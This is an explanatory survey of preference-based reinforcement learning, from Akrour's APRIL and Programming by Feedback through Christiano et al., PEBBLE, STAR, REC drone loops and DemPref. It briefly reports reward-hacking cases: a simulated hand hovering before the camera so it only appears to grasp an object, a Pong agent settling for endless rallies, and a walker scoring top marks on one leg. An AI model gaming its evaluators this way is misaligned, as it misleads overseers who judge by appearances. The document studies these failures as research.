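After a few answers, many different sets of weights still agree with everything the expert has said. PPL picks one of them. APRIL considers them all and looks for the attempt with the highest expected utility of selection,

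EUS(u) = E[ max( J(u), J(u*) ) ]

where u is the new attempt, u* is the best attempt so far, and E is the average over all the weights that agree with the answers. The formula takes the larger of the two scores because the robot keeps whichever attempt the expert prefers.

Suppose only two sets of weights remain, both equally likely, and the best attempt so far scores 0.3 under both. The robot can show attempt A, which scores 0.35 under both sets, or attempt B, which scores 0.8 under one and −0.4 under the other. If B turns out to be worse than the old attempt, the robot keeps the old one, so the expected utility of selection is (0.8 + 0.3)/2 = 0.55 for B and 0.35 for A. APRIL therefore shows B, even though B's average score of 0.2 is lower than that of the old attempt.

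Computing this average exactly takes too long with hundreds of weights, so APRIL uses one approximation for the weights and another for the probability of each answer.

Before the expert answers, APRIL solves the ranking problem twice, once with "the new attempt is better" added to the list of rankings and once with "the new attempt is worse" added instead. It uses each solution in place of the average over all the weights that agree with that answer. Geometrically, those weights fill a region, and their average is its centre of mass. The solution APRIL uses instead is the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the region.

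APRIL takes the probability of an imagined answer to be the inverse of the ranking problem's minimum value. If the answer fits the earlier ones, small weights can satisfy all the rankings, so the minimum is low and APRIL treats the answer as likely. An answer that fits badly requires large weights or shortfalls, which raise the minimum.

Suppose the robot with the lamp considers a third attempt with the histogram (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), in which it spends even more time near the lamp than in the second. The minimum is 8.3 if the expert prefers the third attempt and 57.3 if she prefers the second. APRIL therefore estimates that she is about seven times as likely to prefer the third, a probability of 87%. If all directions of the weights are equally likely at the start, the exact probability is 83%, so the approximation works well in this small case.

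Akrour and colleagues tested the approximations on a larger scale by hiding a random set of weights and letting the program choose among 1,000 candidates. With 10 to 100 weights, the program did about as well as a much slower method that estimated the average from 10,000 samples. As the number of weights increased, the approximations became less accurate and the program's advantage over random choice shrank. PPL's robot experiments could have up to 1,000 states, well beyond the range of this test.

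### APRIL against a demonstration

APRIL's two main experiments, the cancer treatment and the mountain car, compare it with inverse reinforcement learning, which started with an expert's demonstration. Akrour and colleagues wanted to know how many comparisons would make up for the lack of a demonstration. They averaged the results over 101 runs.

In the cancer task, a higher dose shrinks the tumour but raises toxicity. The simulated expert added the tumour size to the toxicity at the end of the twelve months and preferred the lower total. Inverse reinforcement learning found the best policy in its second round, and APRIL matched it after about 15 comparisons.

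In the other task, the car had 1,000 time steps to reach the top of the mountain. The simulated expert preferred the run that reached the top first or, if neither did, the one that came closest. Inverse reinforcement learning needed seven rounds. Akrour and colleagues attribute this to the lack of expert-chosen features, since it had to use the same kind of sensorimotor histogram as APRIL. APRIL again caught up after about 15 comparisons. CMA-ES, a general-purpose search method with no model of the expert's preferences, did not catch up in either task within the number of attempts tested.

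Fifteen comparisons is a small number, and the number varied little between two very different tasks. But a demonstration was available for both tasks, so neither represents the situation Akrour and colleagues proposed the method for.

### The hidden score

The main weakness of the evidence for PPL and APRIL is that all the results depend on a simulated expert that computes its answers from a hidden score. That score is a reward for each whole run, so the researchers could have given it directly to a search algorithm.

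The problem is clearest in the cancer task, where the simulated expert adds tumour size and toxicity together, so one unit of each counts the same. The experiment therefore depends on the kind of arbitrary weighting that makes medical rewards hard to write.

Akrour and colleagues used simulated experts so that others could reproduce the results. A hidden score also lets them measure how good the final policy is. Simulated experts provide a reasonable test of the fourth premise of their argument, that a few dozen rankings are enough, because they show how fast the algorithm learns from an expert whose answers are correct. They do not test the third premise, that a person can rank the attempts. In the two-robot task, the program had an exact count of the tiles the robots had explored while close together. A person watching two long runs would have to estimate this by eye and remember the earlier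 runs.

The simulated expert can also distinguish between failures. Two cars that never reach the top of the mountain may look equally bad to a person, but the program can always measure which came closer. Comparisons between failures matter early on because the first attempts are usually all failures. Akrour and colleagues warned in 2013 that if an expert considers everything bad except the exact target behaviour, the robot has little to guide its search.

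### Allowing for mistakes

APRIL treats every answer as correct, so one mistake can permanently rule out the expert's true weights. When the same team tried APRIL on a real robot, they found they could not ignore such errors. Akrour and colleagues developed a model of the expert's mistakes in 2013 and used it again in Programming by Feedback, their 2014 algorithm.

The model depends on the preference margin z, the amount by which the better attempt really exceeds the other in the expert's own hidden score. It also has an error width δ. If the margin is larger than δ, the expert always answers correctly. Otherwise the probability of a correct answer is

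(δ + z) / 2δ

With a margin of 0.1 and an error width of 0.2, the expert is right with probability 0.3/0.4, or 75% of the time. If the two attempts are equally good, she picks each one half the time, and if the margin is 0.2 or more, she makes no mistakes. In the Bradley-Terry model, by contrast, a small chance of error remains however far apart the attempts are.

The program does not know δ. It assumes that δ is equally likely to have any value between 0 and an upper limit M, and that it can be different for each answer. With a single fixed δ, one unusually large mistake could prevent the program from finding weights that explain all the other answers. Separate values also allow for an expert who changes her mind, or for several people who take turns. Averaging over δ gives the probability of a correct answer as

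½ + (z / 2M) × (1 + ln(M / z))

for margins up to M. M therefore expresses how far the program distrusts the expert. For a margin of 0.1, the program expects a correct answer 88% of the time if M is 0.25, but only 67% of the time if M is 1.

The program starts by treating all directions of the weights as equally likely. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of every possible set of weights by the probability of that answer under those weights. A wrong answer makes the true weights less probable, but rules them out only if the true margin was at least M. Otherwise, later answers can usually correct the error.

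### Planning the next question

Programming by Feedback still selects attempts by expected utility of selection, but it assumes the expert's next answer will be correct. Akrour and colleagues prove that this simplification makes little difference, overstating the expected utility of selection by at most about M/20 for any pair of attempts. The overstatement is largest when the attempts differ moderately in quality, because a wrong choice does little harm when they are nearly equal and the expert will not make one when they are far apart.

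Ideally, the program would ask the question whose answer lets it compute the best policy. But to evaluate one pair of attempts this way, it would have to solve two complete control problems, one for each answer. Paolo Viappiani and Craig Boutilier showed in 2010, for systems that recommend products, that the simpler criterion has the same best value as the ideal one when the answers contain no errors. Akrour and colleagues extend this result to an expert who sometimes answers wrongly, again with a loss of at most about M/20.

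The program searches for the next attempt as follows:

1. It draws one set of weights at random, with more probable sets more likely to come up.
2. It finds the best policy for these weights, usually by ordinary reinforcement learning, and works out the average histogram of that policy's runs.
3. It takes all the sets of weights under which this histogram would beat the best attempt so far, averages them, and finds the best policy for the average.
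4. It repeats the previous step until the policy stops improving, then starts again from other random weights and keeps the best result.

Akrour and colleagues prove that the expected utility of selection never decreases between repetitions. The search can still end at a policy that is only locally optimal, so they restart it several times. In their experiments, fewer than 10 repetitions and 10 restarts were enough.

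For most tasks the program also needs a model of how the robot's actions change its state, which it estimates from random moves. It can then do much of the policy search by computation, whereas the robot in PPL had to try every candidate policy.

### Results in 2014

| Task | What the agent had to do | Comparisons needed | Runs averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | Reach the best of 25 cells when half of its moves fail | 30 | 21 |
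| Cart-pole | Balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 3,000 steps | 2 | 48 |
| Bicycle | Keep a bicycle upright for up to 30,000 steps | 15 | 21 |
| Nao robot, 13 states | Reach a target posture at least 5 actions away | 10 | 5 |
| Nao robot, 20 states | Reach a target posture at least 10 actions away | 24 | 5 |

The first three tasks are simulations with a simulated expert. The bicycle figure is for the most error-prone expert tested, whose error width was capped at 1 (the paper also calls this the "low noise setting"). An earlier method by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli needed about 15 comparisons for the cart-pole and 20 for the bicycle.

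The designers' choice of features explains much of the difference between tasks. In the cart-pole task, they described each run by nine features, one of them centred close to the balanced position, so the program had little left to learn. In the grid world, they used only the time spent in each cell. Akrour and colleagues attribute the slow learning there to this description, which omits which cells are next to each other.

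Results also depend on what the expert pays attention to. *On-board Robot Interactive Training* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2013) reported that only 75% of 41 runs in a similar grid world learned the target behaviour after 60 answers. The simulated expert preferred whichever attempt reached the target first, whether or not the agent stayed there, and the agent went on exploring the rest of the grid. Akrour and his colleagues suspected that the expert should have preferred attempts in which the agent stayed longer at the target. They also blamed the use of too few samples of the possible weights, so the experiment does not show how much each fault contributed.

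In the 2014 paper, Akrour and colleagues also tested what happens when the program assumes the expert is less reliable than she is. In the grid world, they kept the simulated expert's own limit on δ at 0.25 and changed only the limit that the program assumed. The expert made more mistakes when the program assumed 1 than when it assumed the correct value. With a higher assumed limit, the program learns less from each answer and keeps showing poor attempts that are hard to tell apart. With a lower one, it soon shows attempts that differ more clearly, which the expert ranks correctly, and so it learns still faster. This simulated expert is designed to err only on close comparisons, so the experiment shows how the choice of questions can affect the error rate, but a person may also make mistakes because she is tired or has misunderstood the task.

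### Trials with people

Both 2013 papers describe a trial in which people judged the attempts of an e-puck, a small wheeled robot. The task was a simplified version of docking, where two swarm robots line up precisely and connect to form a larger one. A single e-puck had to approach a stationary robot whose lights were on. After each attempt of 80 time steps, the expert put the robot back at its starting position and touched it to activate the front sensors if the attempt was better than the best so far, or the back sensors if it was worse. Akrour and colleagues also describe a third answer, given through the side sensors, for attempts that were neither better nor worse. They had found that some pairs of attempts were equally unsuitable.

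In all five runs, the robot learned to reach the goal after five answers. The experts were the researchers themselves, yet in the third answer of one run, the expert mistakenly preferred an attempt that had spent much less time at the goal. The state in which the robot could see nothing then received the highest weight, and the policy went wrong. The program recovered after the next answer.

The robot needed so few answers because the researchers had already supplied much of the information. They divided the camera image by hand into 16 states, 15 for the distance and direction of the lights and one for when no lights were visible. They also defined five actions and gave the program a model of how each action changes the state. There are about 150 billion ways to assign five actions to 16 states, but five answers with three options each can distinguish at most 243 possibilities, so the rest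 of the information came from the model and the choice of states. Akrour and colleagues call the task easy, because the robot can reach the goal without ever losing sight of the lights.

The Nao in the 2014 paper, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall, learned simple postures such as raising a hand. Akrour and colleagues do not say in the paper who compared its attempts. On their conference poster, they describe its training as "in-situ" and remark that "all experts (and us) made mistakes", which suggests that people other than the researchers gave answers in at least some trials. The figures of 10 and 24 comparisons are only a rough guide, because there were only five runs for each version of the task.

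These trials show that a person can train a real robot by comparing its attempts, and that the algorithm can work despite an occasional mistake. But in both trials the target was a single known state. A reward of 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere would have defined the task, and the program already had the model of actions and states needed to compute a policy from it.

In his lecture *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, Akrour (2024) observed that most research on learning from preferences had used simulated experts, and that little was known about how well they match real people. One exception he described was a 2017 study by Christiano and colleagues, in which paid non-experts compared short clips of an agent's behaviour and a deep neural network learned from their answers.

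## Comparisons with deep networks, from simulated backflips to acrobatic drones

The reward models in PPL and APRIL add up the time a robot spends in each sensorimotor state. This works for a small wheeled robot, but the list of states becomes unmanageable for a video game or a body with many joints. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used a deep neural network (one with several layers) instead of a list of states, and computed the reward directly from the agent's observations and actions. They wanted a method for tasks that people can judge but might not be able to demonstrate, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body very unlike a human's.

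A network with thousands of weights needs more answers than a short list of states does, so each answer has to be quick. Christiano and colleagues showed people clips of one to two seconds instead of whole runs, and the average answer took three to five seconds. By their estimate, they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues but used less than ten times as much human time.

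Christiano and colleagues also tried single frames instead of clips, which worked much worse. People needed a while to understand what was going on even in a very short clip, and beyond a certain length, the time people took grew in proportion to the length of the clip. The researchers aimed for the shortest clips in that range.

The written instructions told people to choose the clip "in which better things happen", judging only what they saw in it and not how the agent had got there. This fits the Bradley-Terry model's assumption about how people judge, an assumption that Knox and colleagues dispute.

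### Training the policy and the reward model together

Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to collect more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. A program cuts clips from the agent's runs and sends pairs of them to a person, who picks one, declares a tie or answers "can't tell". The program discards the pairs that the person can't judge.
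3. Another program keeps refitting the reward model to the answers.

The reward model consists of three networks, each fitted to a different random sample of the answers, and the agent receives the average of their predicted rewards. Where the networks disagree, the answers so far don't determine the reward, so the program draws ten times as many pairs as it needs and shows the person those on which the predictions differ most. This method is much simpler than APRIL's expected utility of selection. Christiano and colleagues call it a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

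They also changed the model of the expert's mistakes. In the Bradley-Terry model, errors become extremely rare when one clip is much better than the other, but people sometimes press the wrong key even when the better clip is obvious. They therefore assumed that one answer in ten is random. This gives even the most surprising answer a probability of at least 5%, so its penalty cannot exceed about 3, whereas under the plain model it can grow without limit.

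The person comparing clips has to keep answering while the agent learns. As the policy improves, the agent reaches situations that did not occur in the early clips, where the reward model's predictions are unreliable. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the answers at the start, the agent in the table-tennis game Pong sometimes maximised a reward that captured only part of the goal. It learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies.

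Christiano and colleagues also had to remove some hidden clues from the benchmark tasks. A run in the simulator normally ends when the robot falls over, so the agent can learn something about the task before anyone has answered a question. They replaced these early endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about. In the video games, they blacked out the score on the screen.

### What people taught the agents in 2017

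The first experiments used eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a one-legged hopper or a four-legged "ant" move to the right. With 700 answers from a person for each task, the agents did nearly as well as agents trained on the benchmark's own reward. Contractors who knew neither the tasks nor the algorithm gave the answers, except on two tasks, where one of the researchers did. For comparison, other agents learned from 350, 700 or 1,400 simulated answers computed from the hidden reward. Depending on the task, a human answer was worth between half a simulated answer and a whole one.

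On the ant task, people did better than the simulated expert. They were instructed to prefer an ant standing upright, which turned out to be a useful intermediate goal. The benchmark's reward included a similar bonus, but it helped less.

The second group of tasks was seven Atari games, with 5,500 human answers for each. The agents learned something in most of the games but often did not match an agent that could see the score. Human answers were usually about as useful as the same number of simulated answers or slightly less useful, and their results were often comparable to those from 40% fewer simulated answers. In Q*bert, the agent trained by people never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, an agent that tries random moves hardly ever overtakes a car, so it rarely sees the reward. People gave credit for any progress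 towards overtaking, and the agent they trained beat the one trained on the real score.

Each of these human results comes from a single training run, and the tasks already had a reward, which the contractors' instructions put into words. For the hopper, contractors were to prefer the robot whose centre moved further to the right and, if that was roughly equal, the one whose centre was higher. The experiments show that people can apply a rule someone already knows reliably enough to train a deep network.

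Christiano and colleagues then taught three behaviours for which the benchmarks had no reward. The hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, after 900 answers given in less than an hour. A two-legged "cheetah" learned to run on one leg after 800 answers, and a car in Enduro learned to stay level with the other cars after about 1,300. This time the researchers gave all the answers themselves. They had no score to report because there was no reward, so the evidence consists of videos.

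They estimated that an Atari game required about $36 of labour at the US minimum wage and about $25 of computing, and concluded that asking for even fewer comparisons would save little more. But 5,500 comparisons are a lot for one person who wants to teach one robot, and later researchers concentrated on reducing the number.

### Getting by with fewer answers

Early questions are often wasted because an untrained agent's random behaviour is as hard to compare here as it was in PPL. Ibarz and colleagues (2018) avoided this by starting Atari training from demonstrations, but an expert who cannot demonstrate the behaviour cannot provide them. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) instead lets the agent explore by itself before anyone answers a question. During this phase the agent is rewarded only for novelty, measured by how far each new state lies from similar states it has already visited.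 It soon produces varied and fairly coherent movements, which are easier to compare.

PEBBLE also makes better use of old experience. Christiano and colleagues chose algorithms that learn only from fresh runs, because recorded rewards may be out of date once the reward model has changed. These algorithms need a great many runs. PEBBLE keeps all the runs and recalculates their rewards whenever the reward model changes, so the agent can keep learning from them.

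With 1,400 answers from a simulated expert, PEBBLE did as well on three walking and running tasks as the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward. Lee and colleagues compared it with Preference PPO, which updates the 2017 method to use a standard algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and has become a common baseline. With up to 2,100 answers, Preference PPO still did worse than PPO trained on the true reward.

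The researchers also taught PEBBLE agents new behaviours, again giving the answers themselves. A four-legged robot learned to wave a front leg after 200 answers, and a hopper learned a backflip after 50, compared with 900 for the 2017 backflip. Nobody scored either backflip, so it is not clear that the two are equally good. In another test, a two-legged walker trained on the benchmark's reward got top marks while walking on one leg. With 200 human answers, it learned to walk on both legs.

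Several later methods build on PEBBLE. SURF uses the reward model's own predictions as additional answers, and QPA draws its questions mainly from behaviour close to the agent's current policy. In 2023, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues first trained a network to represent how actions change the state, which requires no human answers, and then built the reward model on top of it. On three walking and running tasks, their method did as well with 50 answers as existing methods did with 500.

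Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STAR*, address two errors that grow when answers are scarce. The first is overconfidence in the reward model. If the person prefers clip A to clip B, the usual penalty keeps falling as the predicted difference between them increases, so a network with few answers to fit is always under pressure to exaggerate. STAR treats each answer as slightly uncertain. Instead of probabilities of 1 and 0 for the two clips, it aims for 1 − ε and ε. The best difference in predicted return is then

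ln((1 − ε) / ε)

With ε = 0.1 this is about 2.2, and a larger difference increases the penalty.

The other error arises when the agent estimates how much reward an action will eventually bring. It has never tried most actions, and because it chooses the one with the highest estimate, it tends to pick actions it overrates. STAR makes a second, more cautious estimate using only actions the agent has taken, and penalises the policy for departing from the actions this estimate favours. With STAR, the agent's estimates on a running task were 7% too high on average, compared with 25% to 32% for two earlier methods.

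Bai and colleagues tested STAR on six tasks with between 100 and 4,000 answers each. On average, it reached 94% of the score of an agent trained on the true reward. With the same answers, PEBBLE reached 53% and SURF, which was designed to improve on PEBBLE, reached 43%. The ranking of these methods evidently depends a good deal on the tasks and the number of answers. All the answers came from a simulated expert that never made a mistake.

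People also taught STAR agents four new skills, using just 50 answers per skill: a walker marched with its body held low, a cheetah prowled, another cheetah jumped high, and a hopper did a backflip. These skills are the best evidence so far that a person can teach a simulated body something new by judging its behaviour for a few minutes. Like the earlier backflips, they have no score.

Some recent methods need fewer answers from people because they also use a written score. *Integrating task objectives for improved performance of preference-based reinforcement learning* (Hu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) starts with a person's comparisons and gradually replaces them with comparisons made by a "fitness function", such as a count of the objects a robot has moved successfully. Such a function is easier to write than a full reward because it only has to recognise success. *Reason-guided Human Reward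 Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a reward learned from people to the task's existing reward. Both approaches suit a designer who has a rough measure of success and wants to refine it or save labour, but they can't help one who can only say which attempt looks better. Other researchers save labour by having a language model answer in the person's place.

### Teaching a drone to fly loops

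Almost all of this work stayed in simulators. The main recent exception is *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026). Its main task is the power loop, in which a quadrotor (a drone with four propellers) flies repeated vertical circles. The policy receives the drone's position, speed, orientation and rate of rotation, along with its own last command, and sets the total thrust and how fast the drone should turn about each axis.

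A smooth loop and a jerky one can follow nearly the same path, which makes the difference hard to express as a formula. Merk and colleagues nevertheless wrote a shaped reward for comparison. It gives points for speed along a target circle and deducts them for leaving the circle's plane and for rapidly fluctuating commands.

Their algorithm, Reward Ensemble under Confidence (REC), is a modified Preference PPO. It uses five reward networks and works as follows:

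1. The drone explores in the simulator with a reward for novelty, as in PEBBLE.
2. The program pairs up clips of 1.25 seconds, partly at random and partly by looking for pairs on which the networks disagree.
3. The judge picks the better clip of each pair or declares a tie.
4. The program tests each network on the new answers and resets the one that predicts them worst.
5. It refits the networks to all the answers, taking their disagreement into account.
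6. The drone practises with the average predicted reward plus a bonus for situations in which the networks disagree. The program then returns to the second step with the new clips.

The fifth step is where REC departs most from the earlier methods. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference in predicted return. REC also asks how far the networks agree about it. At each time step, the program takes the mean of the five predictions and their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they are spread. It adds up the means over the clip to get a total μ. For the total spread σ, it adds up the squares of the standard deviations and takes the square root. The probability that the judge prefers clip A to clip B is then

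P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, another S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Suppose clip A has a total of 2 and clip B a total of 1. The Bradley-Terry model gives a probability of 0.73 in every case. Under REC, the probability is 0.92 if both totals have a spread of 0.5, and only 0.64 if both have a spread of 2.

If all five networks converged on the same predictions, the spread would fall to zero and the formula would treat the slightest difference as certain. REC therefore adds a penalty that keeps the average spread near a target of 0.05 per step. Resetting the worst network also helps keep the five different.

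The formula for the total spread assumes that the networks' disagreements at different steps are independent. This is doubtful because a network that overrates a certain kind of turn will probably do so for as long as the turn lasts. Over 60 steps with a spread of 0.05 each, the formula gives a total of about 0.4. If each network erred in the same direction at every step, the total would be 3. REC may therefore understate the uncertainty about whole clips.

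The bonus in the sixth step serves the same purpose as PPL's bonus for unfamiliar states, but it depends on the reward model's uncertainty instead of on where the robot has been. For each step, the program draws a random number from a normal distribution with the same spread as the predictions, takes its absolute value and adds it to the reward. The bonus averages about 0.8 times the spread.

### How well REC did

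Merk and colleagues first used a simulated expert that computed 1,000 answers from the shaped reward. They scored the resulting policies with the same reward and averaged the scores over three training runs.

| Training method | Power loop | Walking task |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with the shaped reward | 432 | 931 |
| Preference PPO | 239 | 719 |
| + probability formula with spread | 281 | 778 |
| + bonus for disagreement | 154 | 829 |
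| + resetting the worst network (complete REC) | 382 | 815 |

On the power loop, REC reached 88.4% of the score that PPO achieved with the shaped reward, and Preference PPO reached 55.2%. The gap was smaller on the walking task, a standard benchmark with a simulated two-legged body, where REC reached 88% and Preference PPO reached 77%.

Three runs are few for a task whose results vary so much. The standard deviation between runs was 158 for Preference PPO, 81 for REC and 191 for the shaped reward itself, so chance could account for a good part of the difference on the power loop. Merk and colleagues point out that many agents never get beyond an initial half-flip, so one lucky or unlucky run changes the average considerably.

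The table also does not fully support their explanation of why REC works. They credit the probability formula and the bonus with the largest gains, but on the power loop the score fell by almost half when they added the bonus. It rose well above the baseline only when they also reset the worst network each time. The bonus may do harm when a bad network inflates the disagreement, but this is a guess based on three runs.

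In the next experiment, a human judge saw 1,064 pairs of clips from the simulator and gave 1,000 usable answers. Training and judging together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. The judge also chose the final policy from those saved during training, because a real application would have no score to choose by.

Merk and colleagues then checked the judge's answers against the shaped reward. Excluding ties, the two agreed on 561 of 924 pairs (60.7%), compared with about 50% expected from guessing. Merk and colleagues conclude that the fault lies with the reward, because the judge had designed it and knew exactly what it was supposed to achieve. In their view, people judge a manoeuvre as a whole, by its smoothness, timing and visual impression, which are hard to break down into points for each moment.

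This is plausible and fits the trouble that Booth and colleagues' participants had with a far simpler task. But the figure reflects several causes. The program chose some pairs because its networks disagreed on them, and many of these must have been close calls. A clip of 1.25 seconds may show only part of a loop. The reward also deducts points for fluctuating commands, which a viewer can see only indirectly. Most importantly, the experiment had no second judge, and there is no reported measure of how consistently the first one answered. If the judge would have contradicted their own answers on a fifth of the pairs, even a perfect reward could not have matched all their answers.

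The 88.4% measures how well REC recovers the shaped reward from comparisons, because the simulated expert and the final score both come from that reward. If the reward matches human taste as poorly as Merk and colleagues believe, a policy with a higher score won't necessarily look better to a person.

### On the real drone

Merk and colleagues loaded the policies onto a real 220-gram quadrotor without further training. All four flew continuous power loops: the policy trained on the shaped reward, the Preference PPO baseline, and the REC policies trained by the simulated expert and by the human judge. Getting a policy trained in simulation to fly a real drone is difficult, and preference learning had hardly been used outside simulation before this work. But the flights do not show that REC is better, since the baseline's best policy also flew the loops.

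The policy trained only in a simulator, where it practised for 30 million steps, and the judge watched clips from that simulator. At the real drone's rate of 50 commands a second, this would be almost seven days of continuous flight. The robots that Akrour and colleagues trained in 2013 learned from judgments of what the robots themselves had done, but their task was far easier. Akrour and colleagues gave the lack of an accurate simulator as one reason for PPL, and a designer without one could not use REC in this way.

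Finally, Merk and colleagues taught the drone a vertical figure of eight from human comparisons alone. They wrote no reward for it and kept all the settings from the power loop. The real drone flew this manoeuvre too.

### How much the judge's skill matters

Merk and colleagues argue that when feedback comes as comparisons, the quality of the policy does not depend on the skill of whoever gives it. To support this for the expert in Akrour's argument, an experiment needs a human judge, a task without a usable reward and, if the aim is to program real machines, a real robot. Most of the experiments lack at least one of these.

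| Result | Who compared the attempts | Answers per task | Flown or run on a real robot | Reward available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues: eight robot tasks | Contractors; a researcher on two tasks | 700 | No | Yes |
| Christiano and colleagues: Atari games | Contractors | 5,500 | No | Yes |
| Christiano and colleagues: backflip and two other new behaviours | The researchers | 800 to 1,300 | No | No |
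| Lee and colleagues: backflip and leg-waving | The researchers | 50 to 200 | No | No |
| Bai and colleagues: benchmark scores | Simulated expert | 100 to 4,000 | No | Yes |
| Bai and colleagues: four new skills | People | 50 | No | No |
| Merk and colleagues: 88.4% on the power loop | Simulated expert | 1,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Merk and colleagues: power loop with a human judge | The designer of the reward | 1,000 | Yes | Yes, but it often disagreed with the judge |
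| Merk and colleagues: figure of eight | A person | Same settings as the power loop | Yes | None written |

Only the figure of eight meets all three conditions, and it is a single manoeuvre without a score. Even there, a designer could probably have written a reward by extending the power loop's shaped reward for speed along a circle to two circles, though it might have had the same shortcomings. A demonstration was also possible, since skilled pilots fly power loops by remote control.

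The results show that a person can judge a task without being able to perform it. Nobody could make the hopper do a backflip by setting the force at each joint dozens of times a second, yet researchers taught it to do one by choosing between clips. The final policy is therefore not limited to what the judge could have done at the controls.

It is less clear how much a judge has to know about the task. The researchers who taught the new behaviours understood the algorithm and could tell which early movements might lead to a backflip. The contractors did not, but they had written criteria. Before judging the Atari games, they also had to play for five minutes, because short clips often don't reveal what a game is about. The drone's judge had thought about power loops carefully enough to write a reward for them. Merk and colleagues suggest that non-experts could specify new manoeuvres this way,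 but none of the studies compared skilled and unskilled judges.

Even a knowledgeable judge can only assess what the clips show. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large forces from their robot tasks because people cannot see forces in a video. In an earlier version of the drone paper, Merk and colleagues warn that a judge cannot directly see thrust, rates of rotation or energy use, so a policy may look impressive while controlling the drone poorly. They add that the camera angle can make a manoeuvre look better or worse. In a related experiment from 2017, a simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and an object, where it only appeared to be grasping the object. Merk and colleagues suggest showing several views of each attempt, or the control data beside the video.

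## Few, flawed and deliberately bad demonstrations

An expert who only compares attempts has to wait for the agent to produce something worth comparing. Even if she can't perform the task properly, she may be able to give the agent a better start. Researchers have tried four kinds of help that require less of her than an expert demonstration.

| What the person provides | What she has to know or be able to do |
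|---|---|
| A few rough demonstrations | How to do the task, at least clumsily, with the available controls |
| Poor runs, ranked from worst to best | Which of two runs is better |
| Examples of the finished outcome | What success looks like, and how to obtain an example of it |
| Counter-demonstrations, which start well and get worse | What a good situation is, how to set one up, and what will spoil it |

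Rough demonstrations require some skill at the task, but deliberately bad ones do not. Someone who cannot ride a bicycle can still demonstrate failure by holding one upright and letting it fall.

### Starting from a rough demonstration

*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) combines both kinds of data in an algorithm called DemPref. A demonstration contains a lot of information, but it is often inaccurate, especially if the user has to steer a robot arm with many joints from a keyboard. A comparison is more accurate but contains much less information. Even a skilled demonstration can mislead, because people may want a robot to behave differently from how they do. The paper cites a study in which people did not want an autonomous car to drive as aggressively as they did.

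DemPref assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features that the designer has listed, such as the distance between the robot's gripper and its goal. At first it treats all sets of weights as equally likely. After the demonstrations D₁, D₂ and so on, the probability of a set of weights w is proportional to

exp( β × (J(D₁) + J(D₂) + …) )

where J(D) is the score of a demonstration under those weights and β expresses how far the program trusts the demonstrator. Suppose a demonstration scores 0.8 under one set of weights and 0.3 under another. With β = 2, the program now considers the first set e¹ or about 2.7 times as likely as the second, so it leans towards the first without ruling out the second. After three demonstrations like this, the ratio is about 20. If all three contain the same mistake, the program becomes confident of the wrong weights.

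The program then asks the expert to compare pairs of runs, choosing each pair so that either answer will eliminate as many of the remaining weights as possible. In a refined version, the expert ranks the two new runs together with her own demonstration, and the best of the three replaces the demonstration in the next question. She therefore always sees at least one run that is roughly what she wants.

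In simulations, one demonstration and 10 questions recovered the hidden weights as accurately as 30 questions alone on a driving task, 35 on a spacecraft-landing task and 20 on a reaching task with a robot arm. On the arm task, three demonstrations gave worse results than one, though still better than none. Palan and colleagues attribute this to the demonstrations being worse on this harder task. A program produced all the demonstrations by optimising the true reward, so they were probably less flawed than a beginner's would be.

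Fifteen people then trained a real arm with seven joints to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Each tried inverse reinforcement learning with five demonstrations, and DemPref with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Many struggled with the keyboard. After inverse reinforcement learning, the arm often did not reach for the goal, because the inferred reward gave too much weight to avoiding the obstacle. The participants thought the DemPref robot did the task better and preferred to use DemPref again, but they did not find it easier. Several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for each question. Nobody trained the arm with comparisons alone, so the study does not show how much the single demonstration contributed.

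### When the agent never finds anything to compare

The most discouraging evidence for an expert who cannot demonstrate at all comes from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). Its agents trained on nine games using comparisons of short clips, following the method of Christiano and colleagues. Some agents first imitated a few games recorded by an expert game tester, while others started from scratch. A simulated expert made most of the comparisons using the game score. The largest experiments used 6,800 comparisons per game, which would take a person about nine hours.

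Agents without demonstrations made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, and in Hero they did no better with more answers from the simulated expert. All three games are hard to explore because the player has to do many things right before scoring. Random play produces clips in which nothing good happens, so the simulated expert declares a tie and the reward model learns very little.

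Q*bert is easier to explore, but even there an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 answers beat one with 6,800 answers and no demonstrations. In most of the other games, demonstrations made no clear difference. In Enduro they made the agent worse, because the tester was not very good at the game.

The agents improved significantly with only a fifth of the recordings, typically a single game. But demonstrations did not solve the hard games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the best agents scored about 3,000 points, while the tester averaged 33,000.

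Human judges cannot reliably make up for a lack of demonstrations by encouraging the agent to explore. In some of Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, the contractors who judged clips preferred those in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, but this often trapped it in repetitive behaviour that led nowhere. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors also marked down clips in which the character died, which the game's score does not penalise, and the agent became passive. Encouraging exploration did help the agent in Enduro in Christiano and colleagues' study. It seems to work when progress is visible within a second or two.

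These results bear out Akrour and colleagues' warning that a robot has little to guide its search if all its attempts look equally bad.

### Using a demonstration to interpret the comparisons

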